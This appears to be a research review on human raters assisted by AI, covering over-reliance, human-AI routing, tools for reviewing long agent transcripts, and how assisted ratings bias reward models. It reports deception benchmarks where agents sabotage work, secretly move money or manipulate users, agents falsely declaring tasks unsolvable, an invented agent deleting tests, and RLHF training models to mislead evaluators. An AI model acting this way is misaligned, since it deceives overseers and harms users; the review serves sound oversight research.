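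Training in the subject addresses a lack of knowledge, which suspicion cannot fix. The emissions participants who missed violations of the definitions needed to understand the rules to know which figures to reject. A few instruction screens were evidently not enough, and the time people spent on them barely correlated with accuracy. Proper instruction would mean paying raters for hours of training before they produce any labels, but it should not make them ignore good advice, as general suspicion can. Still, the later rounds of the Gemini study showed that some displays can mislead raters even after practice.

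The benefit of choosing raters who are sceptical of AI depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot. As an invented example, suppose a sceptical rater accepts wrong suggestions eight percentage points less often than a trusting one, but rejects right ones four points more often. The sceptic would be almost three points more accurate on the emissions tables, but almost three points less accurate with an assistant that was right on 90% of tables. Real raters might adjust to the better assistant, but Beck and colleagues found no sign of this when they varied the first three suggestions.

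Selection also costs money. The survey paid £0.75 to each of 3,187 people, but only 1,230 of them completed the labelling task, so it cost about £1.94 per usable participant, almost as much as the fee for the task itself. Keeping only the more sceptical half would double that cost, although a company with a permanent group of raters would pay it only once. Beck and colleagues recommend recruiting a diverse group of raters rather than only sceptics, and collecting data on their attitudes where possible. Subjective labels are a further reason for diversity, because people who distrust AI may also differ from others in what they find offensive or helpful.

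### Does regular assistance erode raters' own skill?

A rater who mostly confirms suggestions gets less practice at finding the answer alone. If that skill fades, checking a suggestion takes more effort and succeeds less often, so accepting it becomes more tempting. A good assistant might instead improve that skill by teaching raters what to look for.

The experiments on over-reliance were too short to reveal much about its long-term effects. Participants in the emissions study judged only ten tables, which Beck and colleagues note may have been too few for fatigue to have an effect. They cite research by S. Wu and colleagues (2025), in which people performed better while working with AI but were more bored and less motivated when they returned to working alone. That research does not show that their skill declined. In the Gemini study, unaided raters improved with practice, but the study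 was not designed to test for a loss of skill, and the less able raters may have dropped out.

A direct test of whether an assistant weakens raters' own skill would randomly assign new raters to work with or without it for several months, and give both groups the same unassisted items at regular intervals. The group without the assistant is needed because practice could hide a loss. If raters with the assistant improved by three points on those items and raters without it improved by eight, the assistant would have reduced the first group's improvement by five points. Unassisted items would take longer to rate, but they would also give developers the up-to-date baseline they need to tell whether the assistant still helps.

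## Can a human rater still add anything when the AI is the better rater?

People working with an AI tool usually do better than people working alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments with different scales, it used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the human or the AI alone.

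How teams compare with the better of the two depends heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. Where people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On bird pictures, people alone scored 81% and teams 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams 69%, four points below the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

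Rating resembles the tasks on which teams did worst. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better of the human or the AI working alone. When people created something, such as text or images, teams showed no significant loss or gain. This comparison is slightly biased against teams, because the better baseline is picked after the scores are known, and its higher score may be partly luck. It is still the right comparison for a developer who is free to choose between human and AI raters. If law or caution rules out full automation, the comparison with people alone matters more.

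Newer AI systems have not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans did only small checks. In an exploratory analysis, teams did relatively better when people and AI divided the work.

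### Two conditions for a gain

Dividing the work between people and an AI can help only if they make mistakes on different items. Suppose an AI rater is right on 80% of items and people are right on 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is wrong and people are right on 14% of all items ($0.2 \times 0.7$). Always choosing the correct rating when they disagree would then raise accuracy to 94%. If people instead miss everything the AI misses, choosing between their ratings can't raise accuracy above 80%.

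The developer also needs a way to identify those items. Sending a random half of 1,000 items to people would correct 70 of the AI's errors but replace 120 of its right answers with wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, show that routing beats the AI alone only if, among the items sent to people, there are more that only the people get right than that only the AI gets right.

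The usual signal is the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points by sending people the sentences from the Gemini study that the AI was least confident about. But even well-calibrated confidence, where ratings made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, does not guarantee a gain. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for judgments with two possible answers. Any fixed rule for combining two calibrated confidences will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Calibration is an average over all items, so it does not guarantee that either party's confidence is accurate on the items where they disagree, which are the only ones where the choice between them matters.

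A better AI can make both conditions harder to meet. In the theoretical model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people with AI advice can outperform both people alone and the AI alone only while the AI is strong enough to help but not strong enough to replace them. That range shrinks the more people's knowledge overlaps with the AI's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calculates that two parties who are each 80% accurate can gain from combining their judgments only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8, and that nearly perfect parties need a correlation close to zero. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models did not meet its own conditions on several forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect.

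### A gain of four questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,586 items from eight sources. The items included puzzles, graduate-level science questions, very hard academic questions, questions about long stories and questions that require a web search. Three sources contained transcripts of AI assistants, and raters judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The researchers dropped a ninth source because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly.

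The AI rater was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which answered each item 20 times. The 420 human raters came from a Prolific pool with experience of evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Using AI tools may have made their mistakes more like the AI rater's. The team used 40% of the items to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

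On these test items the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%. The paper also reports that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, and the other shares follow from the overall scores:

| | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

A perfect router would therefore have reached about 77.8%. If people and the AI had made independent mistakes, people would have been right on about 15.5% of items that the AI got wrong, so their tendency to miss the same items removed almost half of the possible gain. For every item that only people got right, there were three that only the AI got right, so even a fairly good router could lose more correct answers than it gained. In practice the rules sent at least 93% of items to the AI. The 0.4-point improvement amounts to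 four more correct answers, three on web questions and one in science.

Confidence was least useful on the transcripts. Xu and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5. The best confidence signal scored 0.81 on the whole benchmark, but every signal scored about 0.5 on the deception tasks. On one set of transcripts, in which agents did office work and sometimes sabotaged it, the model was wrong about 40% of the time and still confident. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it changes the confidence numbers without separating right answers from wrong ones.

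Yet people and the AI also differed most usefully on these tasks. In one set, an AI tutor secretly tried to make the user do something unsafe. People caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as disguised links. This suggests routing questions by content instead of confidence. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini a list of such patterns and having it choose between people and the AI for each new question. This improved accuracy by about five points on one deception dataset, but lowered it by nearly seven on questions about culture. Across eight datasets, the router did no better than the AI alone.

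### Showing raters the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the human ratings on the items where the AI was least confident. One group of raters saw GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into subtasks and passed the uncertain ones to the rater. The paper's percentages for the 122 test items convert to these numbers of correct answers, with majority votes for the raters:

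| Task | Items | AI alone | Raters alone | Two answers shown | Subtasks delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Puzzles | 46 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deception | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

The two answers helped individual raters more than they helped majority votes. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items the AI got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change.

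On those items, raters adopted the AI's suggestion 61.0% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but raters did no worse than they did without help, so the assistance mainly failed to help them correct the AI. Some of the adopted suggestions were also right, because the second answer could be correct when the first was not. Even in those cases, raters tended to favour the first answer and discount the second. The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for example by giving raters a specific idea to look for in a long story.

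The benefit of routing depends on how many of the AI's errors the raters correct. A perfect router would have got 65 of the 122 items right using the majority votes of unassisted raters, and 63 using those of assisted raters. Using individual ratings, its accuracy would have risen slightly with assistance, from 49.7% to 53.0%. The assistance therefore made raters more accurate mostly by bringing their ratings closer to the AI's, which adds little if the developer already has the AI's rating.

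### How splitting the task lost the question

In the delegation condition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered each one, and gave each answer a confidence score. It passed the subtasks that scored below 0.8, about a fifth of them, to the rater, then combined the results into one answer. The paper's introduction reports that both kinds of assistance improved accuracy on these items. However, delegation lowered the total from 43 correct answers to 36.

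It helped with web questions that required several facts, because a rater could look up each missing one. The gain on long stories is less meaningful because the AI answered 99.5% of those subtasks itself, and the final score only matched the AI's score alone.

On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science set, delegation got one question right out of 12, compared with six for unassisted raters. Many of these questions require a chemist to weigh several clues together, but the subtasks separated the clues. In some cases the AI was confident about every subtask and passed none to the rater, so nobody could catch the wrong conclusion its answers led to. The correct option also always appeared first in this dataset, which may have distorted the comparison.

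Delegation failed on all 17 deception items. In one transcript, the tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them itself. None was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so raters never judged the original question. Guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no items right, so the procedure must have pushed the final answers in the wrong direction.

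Summarising a book in sections can fail in a similar way. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to check whether the assistant's behaviour in each passage fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, so that raters can still see the original question.

The study does not settle whether routing can help. Its power to detect a gain of 0.4 points was only 5.4%, so the researchers would almost certainly have missed a real gain of that size. All the human raters were lay people, and the only AI rater was a small model, GPT-5-mini. Experts might have corrected more of its errors, especially in science, while a stronger model would presumably have left fewer to correct. GPT-5-mini may also have seen some of the public test questions during training.

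### Evenly matched people and models

To give people a better chance, Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, then kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected many others because models were already close to perfect on them. The final 3,957 items included unsafe plans for household robots, lies told by AI models and questions about culture. Majority votes of three human raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

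People alone were right on 12.7% of items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0% accuracy. But routing gained nothing on average across the 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and kinds of assistance that the researchers tested. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party alone. The main obstacle was the lack of a signal that showed when to believe people. Xu and colleagues' gain may have been small because their raters were far less accurate than the AI, but here people were nearly as accurate as Sonnet.

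Assistance made the human ratings less useful for correcting the AI. One group saw up to three candidate answers in random order, without confidence levels, to discourage raters from simply following the AI's top answer. Their majority votes were right on 61.7% of all items, nearly the same as without help, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A revised version of subtask delegation, using Google's Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. Unassisted raters also recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the assisted groups.

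Other factors may explain part of these losses. The records do not show that the team assigned raters to the groups at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models used for comparison could search on two of the datasets. On one of those two, showing raters candidate answers lowered their accuracy by 26.3 points, which could be due to poor suggestions as much as to raters' excessive trust in them.

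### Reasons to keep people that do not rest on average accuracy

Some arguments for human raters would still apply even if an AI rater were more accurate on every dataset. One is that some questions are about what people want. If a developer asks which of two jokes people find funnier, a person's answer helps determine the correct answer, not just estimate it. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether a model acts as people intend also needs human grounding, particularly in unfamiliar situations.

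Human disagreement can also reveal a fault in the standard. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models labelled whether "they" was singular or plural. One model, Kimi K3, was more accurate than most of the people, but people's mistakes turned out to be connected with an inconsistency in the labelling scheme. The researchers might not have noticed it if they had used only the model's labels.

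The objection is that a paid rater is not necessarily the person whose preferences matter. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, raters judged which response the original participant in a conversation had preferred. The majority votes of three strangers were right only 46.1% of the time, and a small Qwen model was right 41.0% of the time. The raters had seen less of the conversation than the participant, so the comparison is not entirely fair to them. But if an AI system can predict people's preferences as well as strangers can, a developer may need people to set the standard and check it occasionally, not to supply every rating. Many preferences also depend on facts, and someone who prefers a medical answer because they wrongly believe it is true has no special authority on that point.

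Human raters may also help because their weaknesses differ from those of AI systems. An AI rater may share blind spots with the model it judges, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). Adding people therefore provided more new information than adding the other model, even though people were no more accurate.

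Human ratings that differ from the AI's can be valuable even when nobody can tell which individual rating to believe. Suppose an AI rater approves every answer that cites an invented source. People are less accurate overall and wrongly reject 20% of good answers, but they reject 50% of the answers with invented sources. In a sample of 200 such answers, people would reject about 100, instead of the 40 expected if the answers were good, and the difference would reveal the AI rater's fault. However, a developer would have to think of grouping the answers by their sources to see it, and people have shared blind spots of their own. A third AI system with a very different design might provide similar variety at a lower price, though the two models in this experiment were not different enough.

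The last argument for keeping human raters is that they give the developer evidence that does not depend on trusting any model. The AI rater's accuracy is measured on items with known answers, and the rater may do worse, or even behave differently, on items where nobody knows the answer. Checking it with another AI system raises the same question about that system.

But people can provide such evidence only where they can judge the output and have not simply followed the AI. A rater who approves work they cannot understand gives the developer false reassurance, which may be worse than openly relying on the AI rater. The argument is therefore a better reason to have people check a sample of items without AI help than to have them sign off every AI rating. Peng and colleagues' theorem also allows a modest human role, since their analysis suggests that a team can safely follow one party if the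 other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

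## How are rating tools built for long or expert work?

A person who checks a sample of AI ratings without help has to read every item in it. A sentence takes a few minutes, but a research paper, a professional document or the record of an AI agent's work over hundreds of steps can take hours. Few raters will read all of something that long, so a tool has to choose passages for them. Raters can then miss a flaw in the parts left out, even if the tool never proposes a verdict. OpenAI's experiments with CriticGPT avoided this problem because the code fitted in a single file.

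### Expert graders working without an assistant

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and wrote detailed justifications. A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert new to a question needed 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch.

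The paper describes no AI help for the graders, but the experts who wrote the tasks did get some. OpenAI models flagged possible faults, such as a missing file or a task that looked too easy. The experts were instructed to treat these comments as suggestions.

The hours spent on checking limit how useful the models are. Suppose an expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time as

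$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time the expert needs for the task, and $w$ the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. For GPT-5, $w$ was 39%, so the total is about $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$ minutes, only 11% less than 404. An assistant that halved the review time without changing the experts' judgments would bring the total down to about 305 minutes.

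Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own responses.

HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, breaks expert judgment into single criteria that physicians mark as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians agreed between 55% and 75% of the time, depending on the criterion, so narrow questions did not remove the disagreement. Experts can also need a long time when they have an agent's full record to review. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three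 engineers compared 40 pairs of plans and code for evaluating agents, with access to the agents' source code and execution records. They took 68 minutes per pair, or about 45 hours each.

### AI reviews at a large conference

In autumn 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried assisting expert judges on a much larger scale, supplying one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that GPT-5 wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

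The system read each paper five times, looking at its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code in two passes and search the web in another. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The team supplied each paper as both a PDF and converted text, because the model had misread equations and tables when given only the PDF.

Authors and members of the programme committee could fill in a survey about each review they saw:

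| Who answered | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |

On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. They did worse on three of the nine criteria. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

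The size of these differences is hard to interpret because different people rated the two kinds of review. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If every author gave every review a 0 and every committee member gave every review a 0.5, AI reviews would come out 0.18 points ahead even though nobody preferred them. Splitting the results by role avoids this problem, and the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members. Authors also have more reason to resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection, whereas the AI made no recommendation.

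Committee members tended to think that AI and human reviews each missed things. Of those who answered about an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Authors were divided on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had left out (34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed). In written comments, respondents credited the AI with finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked. Their most common complaint was that it judged novelty and significance poorly. They also complained that it dwelt on trivial issues and wrote too much.

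Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. People may not notice such an influence, and a change can be for the worse. Since every paper got an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether acceptance decisions improved.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same model with a single prompt. The pass that looked for problems of significance found 82 of the 154 such errors, but the final review mentioned only 69, so some findings never reached the text a person would read. The test included no human reviewers, so it can't show which of these errors people would have caught.

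### Five minutes of comments instead of hours of writing

Experts can also judge first and leave the rest to a model. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, did this at Microsoft to produce reference answers for evaluating AI systems. For each question about a company, finance professionals compared three chatbots' answers side by side, chose the best one, and wrote what they liked about it and what they would change. This took them less than five minutes per question, whereas the researchers estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write an answer.

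The 411 participants supplied 3,853 critiques on 520 questions, about seven per question. Each critique took two to three minutes, so each question required 15 to 22 minutes of expert time, still far less than writing would take. A language model condensed the critiques into themes, checked whether requested features were already present, and revised the answers accordingly. In a second version, the model was given only the vote's winner and had to infer what made that answer better.

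Another 100 professionals then rated the original winner and both revisions without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on comments 7.33, and those based on votes 7.29. Both gains were significant, but the difference between the two revisions was not. On this evidence, the comments added little to the votes on average, perhaps because nearly a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or no longer than five words.

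Weak answers gained the most, up to four points, while answers first rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to unnecessary restructuring and suggest revising only answers below a certain quality. Part of the pattern would probably appear even if the revisions changed nothing, because with about ten raters per question, some original answers score unusually high or low by chance, and the same raters' scores for the revisions would tend to be closer to the average.

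The raters judged how good an answer was as a business document and did not check its facts. In one example, all nine experts chose the answer that presented T-Mobile's profit margins in a table, but that doesn't mean the margins were right. Ling and colleagues warn that revisions can introduce invented facts and that the method does not suit tasks needing exact figures unless someone checks the answers separately. They also tested only the 50 questions where experts had agreed most on the best answer.

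### Finding the step that matters in an agent's record

An agent's record, usually called a transcript, trace or trajectory, can be harder to follow than a research paper, which is written for readers. It mixes reasoning, commands and pages of output. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that a single transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

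The final result can also hide what happened along the way. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that correctly answers a trivia question with the name of the actor Bill McCutcheon. A rater who sees only the answer would approve the run, even though one agent wastes eight rounds of searching and another, asked to confirm that McCutcheon is an actor, reasons that he is a software engineer and replies "yes".

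Annotrace turns records from six formats into an ordered list of steps, with delegated work nested under the step that requested it. A model proposes questions such as "Was this step correct?" and answers them before they go to the rater. The software stores whether each answer came from the person or the model, and a suggestion never overwrites a person's answer, so users can later separate unreviewed suggestions from human labels. The rater may still see the model's answer before forming an opinion. Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), but they do not test whether the answers were right.

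In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students searched failed runs for the step that caused the failure. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview gave them factual summaries to help them navigate the runs, but no opinion on the cause, and they had to support their answers with evidence from the original record. When two students annotated the same run, they named the same step only 40.3% of the time. Counting answers within five steps of each other as agreement raised this to only 50.3%, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart, so the students were often blaming different events. A tool that names one step as the cause could easily increase agreement without improving accuracy.

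Other tools search many records at once. Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, summarises, searches and groups agent transcripts. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of checking each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, then grouping the cases by cause. A systematic review by the UK's AI Security Institute found behaviour that final scores alone would not reveal. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages declaring the task unsolvable from the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn.

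Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, and a reader can open the plan to trace a claim back to them. However, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a step can cite only material passed directly to it, not material cited by an earlier step. If one step summarises 50 transcripts and the next receives only the summary, a reader can trace a claim in the final report to the summary but not to the original transcripts.

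*Atlas* (2026) presents a research agent's run as a walkthrough in which a card for each step explains what the agent did, why, and which files it used or produced. Branches show directions the agent rejected or postponed, which a summary of completed work would probably omit. The runs in its user study lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 files and other items.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight participants answer questions about two agent runs, one in the AgentGUI viewer and one in an existing dashboard with the same kinds of information. With AgentGUI, participants took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, although the researchers note that one low score with the dashboard contributed to the accuracy gap. The questions were about facts in the record, such as which files the agent had produced, and participants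 were told where to look. People need to find such facts to judge a run, but they could find all of them and still miss that the agent had cheated. None of the figures from Annotrace, LongRCA Bench or AgentGUI shows whether these tools help people judge runs more accurately.

### An illustration: rating a 200-step coding task

This invented design shows how the pieces could fit together. An agent has taken 200 steps to repair an online shop that charges tax twice on refunds. The agent was told to leave existing payment records alone. A rater has to accept or reject the work.

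The first screen shows the request, the final changes to the code, and the results of the shop's original tests, which the tool reruns on a clean copy in case the agent altered them. A map below this divides the 200 steps into about a dozen stages with factual headings, such as "Steps 61–94: edits the refund code and runs tests four times". As in LongRCA Bench, the map contains no opinions. A simple program, not the assistant, marks every step that deletes a file, edits a test or touches payment records, and these steps remain visible even if the assistant labels them harmless.

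The tool then shows the assistant's claims, each limited to one fact. For example, "The agent deleted the test for refunds on taxed goods" appears with the step number, 88, and the exact command, and a click opens that step with the steps around it. The software rejects any claim whose quotation does not appear in the cited step. The assistant must also work from the original steps, because of the limit on citations that Transluce describes. A claim that something never happened has no step to cite, so "the agent never ran the full set of tests" links to a list of every test command in the run. The assistant has to report what works as well as what looks wrong, since a list of faults alone would reveal its verdict.

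Citations can't reveal what the assistant left out. The tool therefore also opens ten random steps that no claim cites. Suppose the claims cite 20 steps, and four of the other 180 show a problem. The chance that at least one of the four is among the ten is

$$1 - \frac{170 \times 169 \times 168 \times 167}{180 \times 179 \times 178 \times 177} \approx 21\%$$

That is poor protection for a single run, but over 100 such runs, about 20 would expose an omission. That is enough to show the developer that the assistant overlooks this kind of problem.

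The rater then enters a verdict, a confidence level and the first seriously faulty step. The tool shows the assistant's verdict only after this, to limit anchoring. The rater can then change their own verdict but has to give a reason. The tool logs the rater's initial and final verdicts, the assistant's verdict and version, which steps the rater opened and for how long, and any claims the rater marked as false.

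To find out whether the tool misleads people, the software picks 200 runs at random before anyone has opened them. A second rater from the same pool judges each of these runs without the map, claims or verdict, using only the request, the code changes, the test results and a searchable record. Experts do not have to judge all 200. Where both raters reach the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the run does not affect the difference between them. Suppose they disagree on 56 runs. Experts who have not seen the assistant's output settle those, without knowing which verdict came from which rater:

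| Assistant's verdict | Runs where raters disagree | Rater with the tool right | Rater without it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| All | 56 | 35 | 21 |

With the tool, raters give 14 more correct verdicts in 200, a gain of seven percentage points. They get 24 more right where the assistant is right and ten fewer where it is wrong. Two people will disagree on some runs by chance, but if the tool had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. So the developer has fairly good evidence that the tool misleads raters, even though it seems to help on average.

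The developer can then use the log to choose a repair. If most of the 13 misled raters opened only the steps that the assistant cited, the developer could require raters to look at more of the record before they answer. If they changed a correct first verdict after seeing the assistant's, the developer could stop showing the assistant's verdict. The comparison does not show how often both raters were wrong, so the experts would also need to judge a random sample of the 144 runs on which the raters agreed.

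## What happens to a model trained or scored on assisted ratings?

A rating tool can raise raters' average accuracy and still harm the model that depends on the ratings, because raters who use the same assistant tend to share its mistakes. These shared mistakes don't cancel out over thousands of ratings the way random ones largely do.

### Voting with and without an assistant

In the invented example used earlier, raters score 75% alone and 80% with an assistant: 90% on the items it gets right and 40% on the items it gets wrong. Suppose a developer collects three ratings per item and keeps the majority answer. If unaided raters judge independently, the majority is right on

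$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 84.4\%$$

of items. For assisted raters, the same calculation gives 97.2% where the assistant is right and 35.2% where it is wrong, so overall

$$0.8 \times 97.2\% + 0.2 \times 35.2\% \approx 84.8\%$$

The five-point advantage almost disappears with majority voting, because voting helps only where most raters are right. In 1,000 items, unaided majorities make about 156 errors and assisted majorities about 152. But about 130 of the assisted majorities' errors (85%) are on the 200 items that the assistant gets wrong, where unaided majorities would make only about 31.

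With more raters per item, the assistant becomes a handicap:

| Raters per item | Majority of unaided raters right | Majority of assisted raters right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 84.9% |

With a very large number of raters, the accuracy of the unaided vote would approach 100%, while that of the assisted vote would approach 80%, the accuracy of the assistant alone. The developer would then be paying raters to reproduce the assistant's labels.

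Real raters make some of the same errors even without an assistant. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, voting raised the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters from 75.1% to only 80.6%, whereas five raters with independent errors would have reached about 90%. Voting can also help assisted raters. In a later round, when raters saw only search results and quotations, it raised their accuracy on the uncertain sentences by more than nine points.

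### How training can exploit a shared error

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the two kinds of error affect a reward model differently. Suppose each item is a choice between a right and a wrong answer. When 75% of raters choose the right answer, its best-fitting score is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ higher than the wrong answer's. If tired raters chose the right answer only 60% of the time on every item, the gap would shrink to 0.41, but the right answer would still score higher.

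On items the assistant gets wrong, 60% of assisted raters choose the wrong answer, so the gap of 0.41 favours that answer. Training on three-person majority votes widens the gap to 0.61, because the wrong answer wins 64.8% of those votes.

A reward model can apply such an error to new answers only if the assistant's mistakes have something in common. For example, an assistant might check claims in sentences but overlook numbers in tables. Raters would then approve many answers with wrong numbers in tables, the reward model would give such answers high scores, and the language model would produce more of them. If this raises the share of items on which the assistant is wrong from 20% to 40%, assisted raters' accuracy falls to 70%, below the 75% they reach alone. New ratings would not reveal the problem if the raters still used the same assistant.

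McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics like CriticGPT can remove some human biases but may introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels may make training worse.

### A disputed demonstration

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. People judged the outputs of two small language models before and after training. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

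The rewards approximated human judgment imperfectly. For the stories, the team used two reward models in separate runs. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the team gave the reward if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

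The 45 evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten minutes for each program. These time limits applied only to the evaluation, not to the judgments behind the reward models. None of the evaluators had an AI assistant. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
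|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

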